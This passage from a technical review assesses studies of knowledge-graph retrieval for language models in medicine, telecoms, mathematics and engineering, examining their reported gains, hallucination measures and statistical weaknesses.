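| Which drug treats this disease by acting on this process? (842) | Close match | 13.1 / 13.7 | 15.3 / 17.1 |

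The gains on questions about genes are large, especially for the smaller model. Joy and Su found no systematic benefit on the last type of question. This may be partly because the answer key accepts only one drug even when several would be right.

Retrieval can also introduce errors. On the 798 gene questions, it corrected 119 of GPT-4o's answers but made 49 correct ones wrong, about 9% of those GPT-4o had got right without it. Most of the errors of this kind that the researchers examined for GPT-4o-mini came from missing links or from useful facts buried among less specific ones. A few came from slightly wrong names, such as "chloramphenicol palmitate" for "chloramphenicol".

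The main test also skipped entity linking, because every drug, disease and process in the questions already had its graph identifier. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 found all the necessary names in 89 to 99% of questions. A complete system would therefore probably score a little lower, and perhaps much lower on questions that real users type.

Joy and Su compared BTE-RAG with another retrieval system, GeneGPT, which calls the web services of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. On the drug mechanism questions, GPT-4o scored 43 to 44% with GeneGPT, far below the 69.8% it scored without retrieval. Beating GeneGPT is therefore weak evidence that a graph is better than other kinds of retrieval.

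### GeneGenie's different kind of graph

*GeneGenie* (Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much larger gain on GeneTuring, a benchmark of 1,600 questions about genes, proteins and DNA sequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of six models answering from memory, with 253 correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with GeneGenie, answering 1,158 correctly.

The "graph" in GeneGenie is a fixed five-step workflow, not a knowledge graph. The system plans its work, chooses which of three collections to search, retrieves entries by similarity, runs tools and writes an answer. The collections come from curated databases, but the system searches them as text. One of the tools is BLAST, which finds where a DNA sequence matches a known genome, a task no model could do reliably from memory.

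The comparison also favours GeneGenie on answer format. The main score requires an exact match with the reference answer. GeneGenie's last step includes detailed formatting rules, for example for writing a position on a chromosome, while the models tested without GeneGenie received only the question. Some of their answers may have been correct but marked wrong because of their format. Formatting can't explain the whole gain, since two language models that scored answers by meaning also rated GeneGenie's higher, by more than four points out of ten on average.

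GeneGenie's results vary widely by task. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it correctly answered 99% of questions that required translating DNA into amino acids, which a program can calculate, but 47% of those about links between genes and diseases and 3% of those about identifying protein-coding genes. Abdelsalam and colleagues did not test the system with individual steps removed. Their study is good evidence for giving models databases and tools, but it doesn't show that a knowledge graph helps.

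Other studies are also easy to mistake for tests of graph retrieval. *A retrieval-augmented knowledge mining method with deep thinking LLMs for biomedical research* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph from 15,585 cancer papers but uses it to write test questions, while its question-answering system retrieves ordinary text.

### Public facts, invented facts and text

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested whether a graph helps with facts that models may already know. They used PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes, to answer questions from MedQA, a set modelled on US medical licensing exams. One version put triples near the question's entities in the prompt. In the other, GPT-4.1 wrote Cypher queries and revised them if they failed:

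| Answering model | No graph (%) | Nearby triples (%) | Cypher queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

Chance could explain all of the differences. Each score comes from only 150 to 200 questions, so the test could have missed a real gain of a few points. In an early trial with eight questions, the graph appeared to help weak models by 25 points and hurt strong ones, but this pattern did not appear in the full test.

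The researchers then invented drugs, diseases and symptoms that no model could have seen in training. On four-option questions, all four models scored between 21 and 24% without the graph, about the same as guessing, and between 98.7 and 100% with it.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only when the model doesn't already know the facts and can't infer them. The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. In their direct test of known facts, every model already scored 100% on 24 textbook questions, so no improvement was possible. MedQA's questions describe patients, and PrimeKG may not contain the information needed to answer them. The researchers report that 82% of the queries succeeded, but they counted any query that returned something as a success.

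Joy and Su's results also show that public facts aren't always redundant. Their sources are public, yet GPT-4o gained almost nine points on the drug mechanism questions. A public fact is redundant only if the model can already recall it reliably, and newer models can probably recall more of these facts.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found that a model did just as well with text as with a graph when they gave it the right passage. They wrote 40 invented facts into source documents and asked two questions about each. The model scored 20% without the documents, 100% with the relevant passage in the prompt, and 100% after a program had extracted the facts into a graph. They supplied the passage directly, so the test didn't measure whether text retrieval could have found it.

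The graph needed 40 calls to a language model, one to extract each fact, while the text version needed 80, one for each question. This saving depends on how often people ask about the same fact. If each fact had come up only once, both methods would have needed 40 calls.

The study also found that models can sometimes answer questions about new facts correctly. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked about 13 drugs that the FDA approved in 2026, after most of the models' training data ended. The models chose the right drug about 84% of the time without help, apparently because drug names contain clues. For example, a name ending in "-penem" suggests an antibiotic. The only drug they consistently got wrong was pivekimab sunirine, whose name gives no clue about the rare blood cancer it treats.

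Both researchers work for the company that makes the graph database used in the study. Their finding of no benefit on MedQA is more believable because it doesn't help the company's business. It also fits the mixed medical results on GraphRAG-Bench.

### Five models on five graphs

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani, 2026) tests models on both multi-hop questions and hallucination. The test uses DrugBank, a database of medicines, and four graphs of neuroscience and genetics. Of its 150 questions, 50 need one hop, 70 need several, and 30 need broader reasoning across parts of the graphs.

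Each model answered once from memory and once by writing a query that a program then ran. The table gives exact-match scores in the order memory / graph, followed by the published hallucination rates:

| Model | One hop (%) | Multi-hop (%) | Reasoning (%) | Hallucination, memory (%) | Hallucination, graph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92 / 95 | 80 / 88 | 78 / 85 | 7 | Not reported |
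| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 88 / 90 | 68 / 72 | 65 / 70 | 15 | Not reported |
| Llama 3 | 85 / 88 | 55 / 55 | 52 / 50 | 22 | Not reported |
| Qwen | 83 / 86 | 54 / 54 | 50 / 48 | 18 | Not reported |
| BioGPT | 78 / 80 | 40 / 45 | 38 / 42 | 30 | Not reported |

GPT-5.1 gained eight percentage points on multi-hop questions, or about six more correct answers out of 70. Llama 3 and Qwen gained nothing on these questions and scored slightly lower on the reasoning questions, though a drop from 52% to 50% amounts to less than one question out of 30.

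A likely reason is that the weaker models wrote worse queries. GPT-5.1's queries returned the right data 91% of the time, compared with 72% for Llama 3 and 70% for Qwen. But query quality can't be the whole explanation, because BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical papers, wrote the worst queries (63%) and still gained five points on multi-hop questions.

Even the larger gains are uncertain. Sarabadani and colleagues describe statistical tests but don't report their results. Some of the scores are impossible for a single run. Each of the 50 one-hop questions is worth two percentage points, so a model can score 94% or 96% but not 95%. The scores might be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't describe any. The answer key comes from queries on the same graphs, so a model loses points for correctly recalling a fact that the graphs leave out.

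The paper's claim about hallucination has even weaker support. The paper concludes that using the graphs reduced hallucination in every model, but its tables give hallucination rates only for answers the models gave without the graphs, so readers can't tell how large the reduction was.

The definition of hallucination would favour the graph even if both rates were available. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any claim that isn't in the graph, so one copied from a query result nearly always passes. An answer from memory fails if it adds even one true fact that the graph lacks, as "lovastatin" would with the small drug graph.

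Bad queries can also lower the hallucination rate. If a query is invalid, the system returns an empty answer, which makes no claims and so can't contain a hallucination. If a valid query follows the wrong relation, it may return facts that are in the graph but don't answer the question.

Three experts labelled the errors without knowing which model had made them, and they agreed well. Their agreement shows that they applied the categories consistently, but a claim missing from the graph could still be true. A fairer test would check the claims in both sets of answers against outside sources and count empty answers separately.

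### How many hallucinations a graph could remove

A graph supplies facts, so it can most directly prevent errors caused by missing knowledge. In a study by Kim and colleagues, however, physicians traced 64 to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The study defines a medical hallucination broadly, as any misleading medical content a model generates.

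Suppose a medical assistant produces 100 such hallucinations, and 64 to 72 of them come from faulty reasoning. A complete graph that the model always used correctly would then remove at most 28 to 36. If the graph contained 80% of the missing facts and the model used them correctly 90% of the time, it would remove about 20 to 26.

This limit is rough because it assumes that the graph does not improve reasoning. A graph that records how a drug works might prevent some causal errors. The percentages also describe the hallucinations that remained in this study. If techniques such as web search had already filled many gaps in a model's knowledge, a graph could remove a larger share of the errors from a model without them.

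A case reported by HLTH (2026), a health industry site, shows why giving a model more facts may not correct its mistakes about timing. Several models attributed a patient's cough to enalapril, a blood pressure drug, although the cough had started before the first dose. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes worked out the right order but did not use it in its answer. Some models recommended stopping the drug, which could leave the patient with uncontrolled blood pressure.

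Enalapril can cause a cough, so a medical graph would probably contain that fact. If a model wrongly blamed enalapril for a cough that began before the first dose, retrieving the fact would make the wrong answer look better supported. A graph of the patient's own history would be more useful if it stored the dates of the first dose and the first symptom, because a program could then compare them and reject the explanation.

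The first version of Kim and colleagues' study, from March 2025, describes similar failures with information the models already had. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise checked answers from five models, including GPT-4o and o1, about 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Hallucination rates ranged from 0 to 22% for diagnosis and reached 24.6% for ordering events.

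Some answers also left out important details. One timeline omitted a patient's history of oxycodone and cocaine use, and one analysis of laboratory results did not mention a dangerously high lactate level. Both details were in the case reports, so a graph of general medical knowledge would not have supplied anything new.

Kim and colleagues also tested MedRAG, which retrieves facts from a medical knowledge graph, on Med-HALT, a benchmark of medical hallucinations. They found that retrieval can help less when a model struggles to reconcile the retrieved facts with what it already knows. Asking the models to reason step by step gave the newer ones moderate but more consistent gains. All of these models are now old, so the share of errors from reasoning may have changed.

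### Patient records and clinicians' judgements

*MED-COPILOT* (2026) tests a task closer to patient care than exam questions or database lookups, using 1,000 anonymised intensive-care notes from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. Each model received the patient's symptoms, the findings and the doctor's assessment, and wrote a treatment plan. All the models tested, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5, scored better with a combination of graph retrieval and records of similar patients than with no retrieval.

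The main scores measure how closely each plan resembles a reference plan in wording and meaning, so a plan with one wrong dose could score higher than a safe plan that took a different approach. The results show that retrieval made the plans more like the ones doctors wrote, but not that it made them safer.

*Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) uses a graph to suggest follow-up questions about a patient, which is a less risky task. Adding a graph improved results by more than 5% over methods with no outside knowledge. Retrieving triples worked about as well as retrieving concepts. Considering possible diagnoses helped more than using the patient's health record.

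*CuraView* (2026) instead uses graph retrieval to check medical text against evidence about the individual patient. This is promising because it could catch a claim that is true in general but wrong for that patient, such as the explanation of the enalapril cough.

Evidence from clinicians is more limited. Annotators in Kim and colleagues' study looked for harmful errors, but the models had only the case reports and no graph. Sarabadani and colleagues had experts rate 150 responses for correctness and usefulness, but they don't report the ratings. To find out whether a graph makes medical answers safer, clinicians would need to judge answers based on the same patient records and produced with the graph, without it, and with text retrieval. They would need to do this without knowing which method produced each answer.

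## Evidence from telecoms, mathematics and engineering

Telecoms should suit a knowledge graph well, because published standards contain many of the facts engineers need and networks produce data on their own changes within seconds. Mathematics is less promising, because problems usually require reasoning, and looking up definitions is only a small part of the work. Equipment maintenance falls between the two.

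### Telecoms standards and live networks

The main telecoms study comes from McGill University and Samsung. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom using Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, call their system KG-RAG, though it has no connection to the medical system of that name. Its graph draws on standards from 3GPP, the body that specifies mobile networks, and on rules for open radio equipment, manufacturers' guides and network logs. The system builds and updates the graph like this:

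1. A program extracts triples using phrase rules and language models. For example, it links a type of 5G slice (a part of the network set up for one kind of traffic) to the service it suits.
2. Another program predicts missing links. It gives every entity and relation a vector, trained so that subject plus relation lands close to object, and proposes links that fit this pattern.
3. The system keeps a predicted link if the ontology allows it, its score is high enough, and the system can record a source and date. If a predicted link conflicts with an extracted triple, the extracted triple wins.
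4. When someone changes the network, for example by tilting an antenna, the system updates the graph.

Extracted triples come with a document and paragraph number, but a predicted link has only a general source and a timestamp, so an auditor may find no sentence that states the link.

To answer a question, the system uses fixed templates to turn the most relevant triples into sentences, then gives them to GPT-4o-mini. Yuan and colleagues tested it on three question sets: Tspec-LLM, TeleQnA and ORAN-Bench-13K. They compared it with GPT-4o-mini alone, plain text retrieval, RAPTOR, and self-RAG, in which the model refines its own searches. The graph system did best on all three sets, with an average improvement of 14.3% over plain text retrieval and 21.6% over the model alone. The paper doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

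The text baseline in the 2026 study may have been weak. In *Enhancing Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecommunications using Knowledge Graphs* (2025), largely the same researchers reported 48% accuracy for a model alone, 82% with text retrieval and 88% with a graph. Text retrieval thus supplied 34 of the 40 percentage points gained, compared with only about a third of the gain in the 2026 study. Different questions may explain some of the difference, but the 2026 paper doesn't specify whether the text baselines could search the same sources as the graph. If they couldn't, part of the graph's lead comes from having more documents.

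Yuan and colleagues also divided hallucinations into four types:

| Type | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unverifiable | Nothing in the retrieved triples or the cited standards and logs supports the claim |
| Outdated | The answer relies on a superseded standard or network setting |
| Fabricated | The claim contradicts an authoritative source |
| Off-topic | The answer doesn't address the question |

They report that the graph system had the lowest rate of every type, but they show the rates only in a bar chart, without giving the values. They also don't say whether people or a language model labelled the answers. The definition of "unverifiable" could favour the graph system, as the definition of hallucination did in the medical study by Sarabadani and colleagues, because GPT-4o-mini alone has no triples or documents to support even its true statements.

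The update test gave clearer results. The researchers fed in a stream of simulated network changes and asked questions whose answers depended on the latest one. With a graph that kept updating, 84.0% of answers were correct and 11.4% were out of date, compared with 72.1% and 37.8% with a frozen graph. The updating graph typically led to a correct answer 5.2 seconds after a change.

The figures for the frozen graph add up to more than 100%, which shouldn't happen if out-of-date answers count as wrong. The scoring may have accepted some out-of-date answers, or the two measures may cover different questions. The researchers also built the starting graph partly from the question sets TeleQnA and ORAN-Bench-13K, and don't say whether they left out the answers. The test compares fresh data with stale data, so a text index or an ordinary database that received the same updates might have done as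 well.

### Mathematical definitions for small models

OpenMath is a standard that lets mathematical programs exchange formulas without losing their meaning. Its dictionaries define symbols and list their properties. For example, the entry for the greatest common divisor (gcd) relates it to the least common multiple (lcm):

```
gcd(a, b) × lcm(a, b) = a × b
```

In *Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference*, Labre (2026) tested whether such definitions help small models solve 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. A language model first lists the concepts in a problem. Keyword and vector searches then find 50 candidates among 1,040 OpenMath symbols, and a small reranking model scores each for relevance from 0 to 1. The program keeps every definition that scores above 0.7 and always keeps at least three. The prompt includes an instruction to use the definitions "if relevant".

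Only 24.2% of the problems had good coverage in OpenMath, meaning at least one definition scored 0.5 or higher, while 65.8% had poor coverage, with no definition reaching 0.2. Precalculus had the best coverage, at 37.5%, because OpenMath defines trigonometric functions well. Geometry had the worst, at 14.6%, because OpenMath lacks basic shapes and formulas for their areas.

The wording of a problem also affects coverage. Three of the five easiest number theory problems had good coverage, but only one of the ten at the next level did, where problems about ages or earnings replace direct questions such as "What is gcd(48, 18)?" A low score can therefore mean that the reranker failed to match the problem to a concept that OpenMath contains.

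Adding the definitions had these effects on accuracy:

| Model | One attempt | Up to five attempts, all 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Worse at every relevance threshold | Better |
| Gemma2-9B | Slightly worse at low thresholds, better at high ones | Better |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained for mathematics | Better at every threshold | Better |

Labre suggests that the 2B model is too small to handle both a problem and its definitions. He argues that stricter filtering helps the 9B model by removing distracting definitions. But a higher threshold also excludes any problem whose best definition scores too low. All 500 problems remain at a threshold of 0, 121 at 0.5 and 75 at 0.9. The 9B model may have improved because the remaining problems were different.

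The groups become tiny when Labre also divides them by subject. He reports that Qwen gains 33.3 points on geometry at the 0.9 threshold. Only six geometry problems had a definition scoring 0.5 or higher, so this gain is either one problem out of three or two out of six. The 11.1-point loss in number theory for both Gemma models must be one problem out of nine. Labre interprets several such results as paradoxes, but most could easily be chance.

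### Repeated attempts and stability

The five-attempt results might seem to show that definitions make answers more stable, but they can't. The program stopped as soon as an attempt matched the answer key, so a problem counted as solved if the model got it right once in five tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

```
P(at least one of five correct) = 1 − (1 − p)^5
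P(all five correct)             = p^5
```

A model that is right 30% of the time would give at least one correct answer in five independent attempts 83% of the time, but would get all five right only 0.2% of the time. A user without an answer key wouldn't know which attempt to trust.

Definitions could raise the five-attempt score by making a model's answers less consistent. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 50% with either one attempt or five. If irrelevant definitions then gave it a 40% chance on every problem, its score would fall to 40% with one attempt but rise to 92% with five. Gemma2-2B shows a milder version of this pattern, with losses on one attempt and gains on five. Labre's explanation, that extra attempts let the model recover from misreading the definitions, also fits. Telling the two explanations apart would require running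 every problem a fixed number of times and reporting how often the answers agree.

### A correct definition and a wrong derivation

A definition can give a model the meaning of a concept, but the model still has to identify when the concept applies and use it correctly. Suppose three buses leave a station together and then run every 12, 18 and 30 minutes. To work out when they will next leave together, a model has to identify that the problem calls for the least common multiple of the three intervals, then calculate it correctly.

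The answer is lcm(12, 18, 30), which is 180 minutes. A model with the OpenMath entry for gcd might multiply the three numbers to get 6,480, divide by their gcd of 6, and answer 1,080 minutes. Dividing the product by the gcd gives the lcm only for two numbers. In the entry, gcd applies to "two or more integers", so the mistake is easier to make. A model could also use a correct definition of gcd but choose the wrong operation, calculating the gcd instead of the lcm and answering 6 minutes.

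Checking the steps addresses this kind of error more directly. Labre cites rStar-Math, which uses code to verify its reasoning and raised the same Qwen model's score on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%. All three models in Labre's study are far behind today's best models, which have much less need for basic definitions such as that of gcd.

### An ontology about pizza

Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, ran a small test in which the ontology covered the subject almost completely. They pasted the Pizza Ontology, a teaching example with 100 classes such as types of pizza and topping, into the prompts of six models. They asked 51 questions and measured how similar each answer's vector was to a reference answer's vector.

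With the ontology in RDF/XML format, similarity rose from 45.7% to 60.3% for Qwen2.5-72B but fell from 39.7% to 34.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Results also varied by the kind of question. Llama-3.3-70B's similarity rose from 58.7% to 82.7% on simple facts about particular pizzas, but fell from 46.2% to 36.0% on questions that combined several conditions. There were only seven simple questions and six combined ones.

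The paper concludes that the ontology reduced hallucinations, but vector similarity doesn't measure them. Some of the gain probably comes from shared vocabulary, because a model that has just read the ontology will use the same names as the reference answers, such as "VegetableTopping".

The test helps explain why RDF/XML did worst in Canedo's comparison. In this test, RDF/XML used readable names instead of codes and was the best format for the four larger models, so the names probably matter more than the syntax.

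### Equipment maintenance at Bosch

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a graph system for repairing factory equipment in *SuSi-RAG*. Most of them work for Bosch, which uses the system, but they report their sample sizes and limitations clearly.

The graph stores each past repair as an event linked to a station, component, error code and so on. When an engineer describes a fault, GPT-4.5 extracts the same fields from the description. A program compares them with each past event, using vector similarity for descriptions and exact matching for codes. Experts set the weights, with 0.40 for the description of the fault, 0.15 each for component and error code, and 0.10 each for station, process and production line. The score is

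```
score = [ Σ w(k) · match(k) / Σ w(k) ] / ( 1 + 1/m − 1/n )
```

The lower sum includes the weight of every field in the past event, n is the number of those fields, and m is the number that the question also mentions. For example, if an event has all six fields, and the question matches its station and component exactly and its description with a similarity of 0.8, the weighted match is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.57, which the denominator lowers to 0.49. If the question mentioned only one field, the denominator would nearly halve the score, which stops an event from ranking high on a single match. The program then combines this ranking with two text-based rankings.

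The researchers compared it with plain text retrieval, which also had a reranker, on 26 questions with expert answers:

| System | Right document first | Right document in top three | Expert rating of answers, 23 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, reranked | 16 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 44.9 |
| SuSi-RAG without reranking | 18 of 26 | 25 of 26 | Not reported |
| SuSi-RAG | 25 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 84.1 |

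SuSi-RAG ranked the right document first for nine questions where plain text retrieval did not, and the reverse never happened, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But seven of those nine successes depended on its text-based reranking. Matching events in the graph may add only a little over a good text system, and the study is too small to tell.

The gap in answer quality is harder to explain by retrieval alone, since the text system nearly always had the right document in its top three. It may arise because SuSi-RAG gives the model the complete record of a repair, while the text system supplies fragments. The paper lists a passage length of 500 characters, which could easily split a repair procedure. Returning whole documents would be a simple alternative to test before building a graph. SuSi-RAG makes little use of multi-hop search when it picks an event, so an ordinary table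 with the same fields might work too.

Bosch has run SuSi-RAG on a production line for eight months. Users flagged 529 of its 10,664 answers, and experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong, which is 3.75% of all answers. Nobody checked the unflagged answers, so the true error rate is probably higher. Zhang and colleagues therefore call 96.25% an upper bound on accuracy.

The system also records questions for which it finds no relevant past repair. One station accounted for 72 of them. These records are a useful measure of coverage because they show which missing facts people ask about.

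### Aviation repairs and chemical reactions

Ai, Karr and colleagues (2025), in *KEO*, compared graph and text retrieval on short aviation incident reports from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Their graph weights each link by how often it appears in the reports. For example, the link between frozen fuel tank sumps and engine failure has a weight of 21, while the link between water in the fuel system and engine failure has a weight of 8. The program finds entities similar to the question, follows links outward, keeps the strongest connections and adds cluster summaries.

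They asked 83 broad questions, such as which failures recur in different seasons, and 50 questions about what repair to carry out. The repair questions came from a separate dataset that neither method could search, so the models had to apply what they found to new cases. Two language models rated the answers from 1 to 5:

| Answering model | Judge | Broad questions, none / text / graph | Repair questions, none / text / graph |
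|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | GPT-4o | 3.70 / 4.12 / 4.31 | 3.75 / 3.84 / 3.86 |
| Phi-4 14B | GPT-4o | 3.68 / 3.90 / 4.09 | 4.01 / 4.17 / 3.96 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | GPT-4o | 3.39 / 3.84 / 3.87 | 3.70 / 3.72 / 3.68 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3.3 | 4.29 / 4.47 / 4.87 | 3.90 / 3.96 / 3.93 |
| Phi-4 14B | Llama-3.3 | 4.32 / 4.33 / 4.44 | 4.24 / 4.37 / 4.18 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | Llama-3.3 | 4.13 / 4.32 / 4.39 | 3.78 / 4.00 / 3.80 |

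Graph retrieval did better than text retrieval in every comparison on broad questions, but worse in five of the six comparisons on repair questions. With Phi-4, it made repair answers worse than no retrieval did. A repair answer needs a specific action, which a similar past report may state but a summary of common patterns may omit.

The result for broad questions is less convincing than it looks. Without a reference answer, a judge may reward a response that sounds comprehensive even if the pattern it describes isn't real. Building the graph from 500 reports instead of 100 also barely changed the scores (Gemma's rose from 4.34 to 4.37), although five times as many reports should give a much better view of recurring failures. Ai and colleagues say that people need to check such answers in safety-critical work.

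The evidence from chemistry is mostly about supplying facts and writing queries. In *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models answered fewer than half of the multi-hop chemistry questions without context, and nearly twice as many with it. The researchers used a graph to write the questions but gave the models the full context directly, so the test shows how much the missing facts mattered but not whether searching a graph would have found them.

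*Grounding Large Language Models in Reaction Knowledge Graphs for Synthesis Retrieval* (2026) has a model write Cypher queries over a graph of chemical reactions. For multi-step routes, a common mistake was to treat the target molecule as the starting material, which reverses the chain. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed most of the common errors. A second model that checked queries against a list cut some errors by about 80% when the prompt had no example, but brought no clear improvement when it had one. A good example may therefore prevent many of the errors a checker would catch, without the need to run a second model.

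### Coverage, kind of error and baseline

Three conditions help explain why these results differ: whether the graph covers the questions, whether the model lacks a fact or reasons badly, and how strong the alternative to the graph is.

| Study | Coverage of the questions | Main difficulty for the model | Alternative tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, telecoms | Not measured, but the graph may include the question sets | Missing or outdated facts | Text retrieval, perhaps with fewer sources | Graph ahead |
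| Labre, mathematics | Good for 24.2% | Reasoning | No definitions | Depends on the model |
| Babaei Giglou and colleagues, pizza | Nearly complete | Missing facts, some reasoning | No ontology | Larger models gain |
| Zhang and colleagues, factory repairs | High, with a source document for each question | Missing facts | Text retrieval with reranking | Graph system ahead on 26 questions |
| Ai and colleagues, aircraft repairs | Answers deliberately left out | Applying past cases to new ones | Text retrieval from the same dataset | Text equal or slightly ahead |

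The graph systems did best where the model lacked a fact that the graph contained. The pizza questions that combined several conditions suggest that coverage alone isn't enough. Labre suggests skipping the definitions when coverage is poor, which would be a sensible default in other fields too.

The studies in the table differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one condition. The baseline is the easiest to examine because some studies tested more than one. In the earlier telecoms paper, the graph's advantage was 40 points over the model alone but six over text retrieval, so the first comparison by itself would greatly overstate what the graph added.
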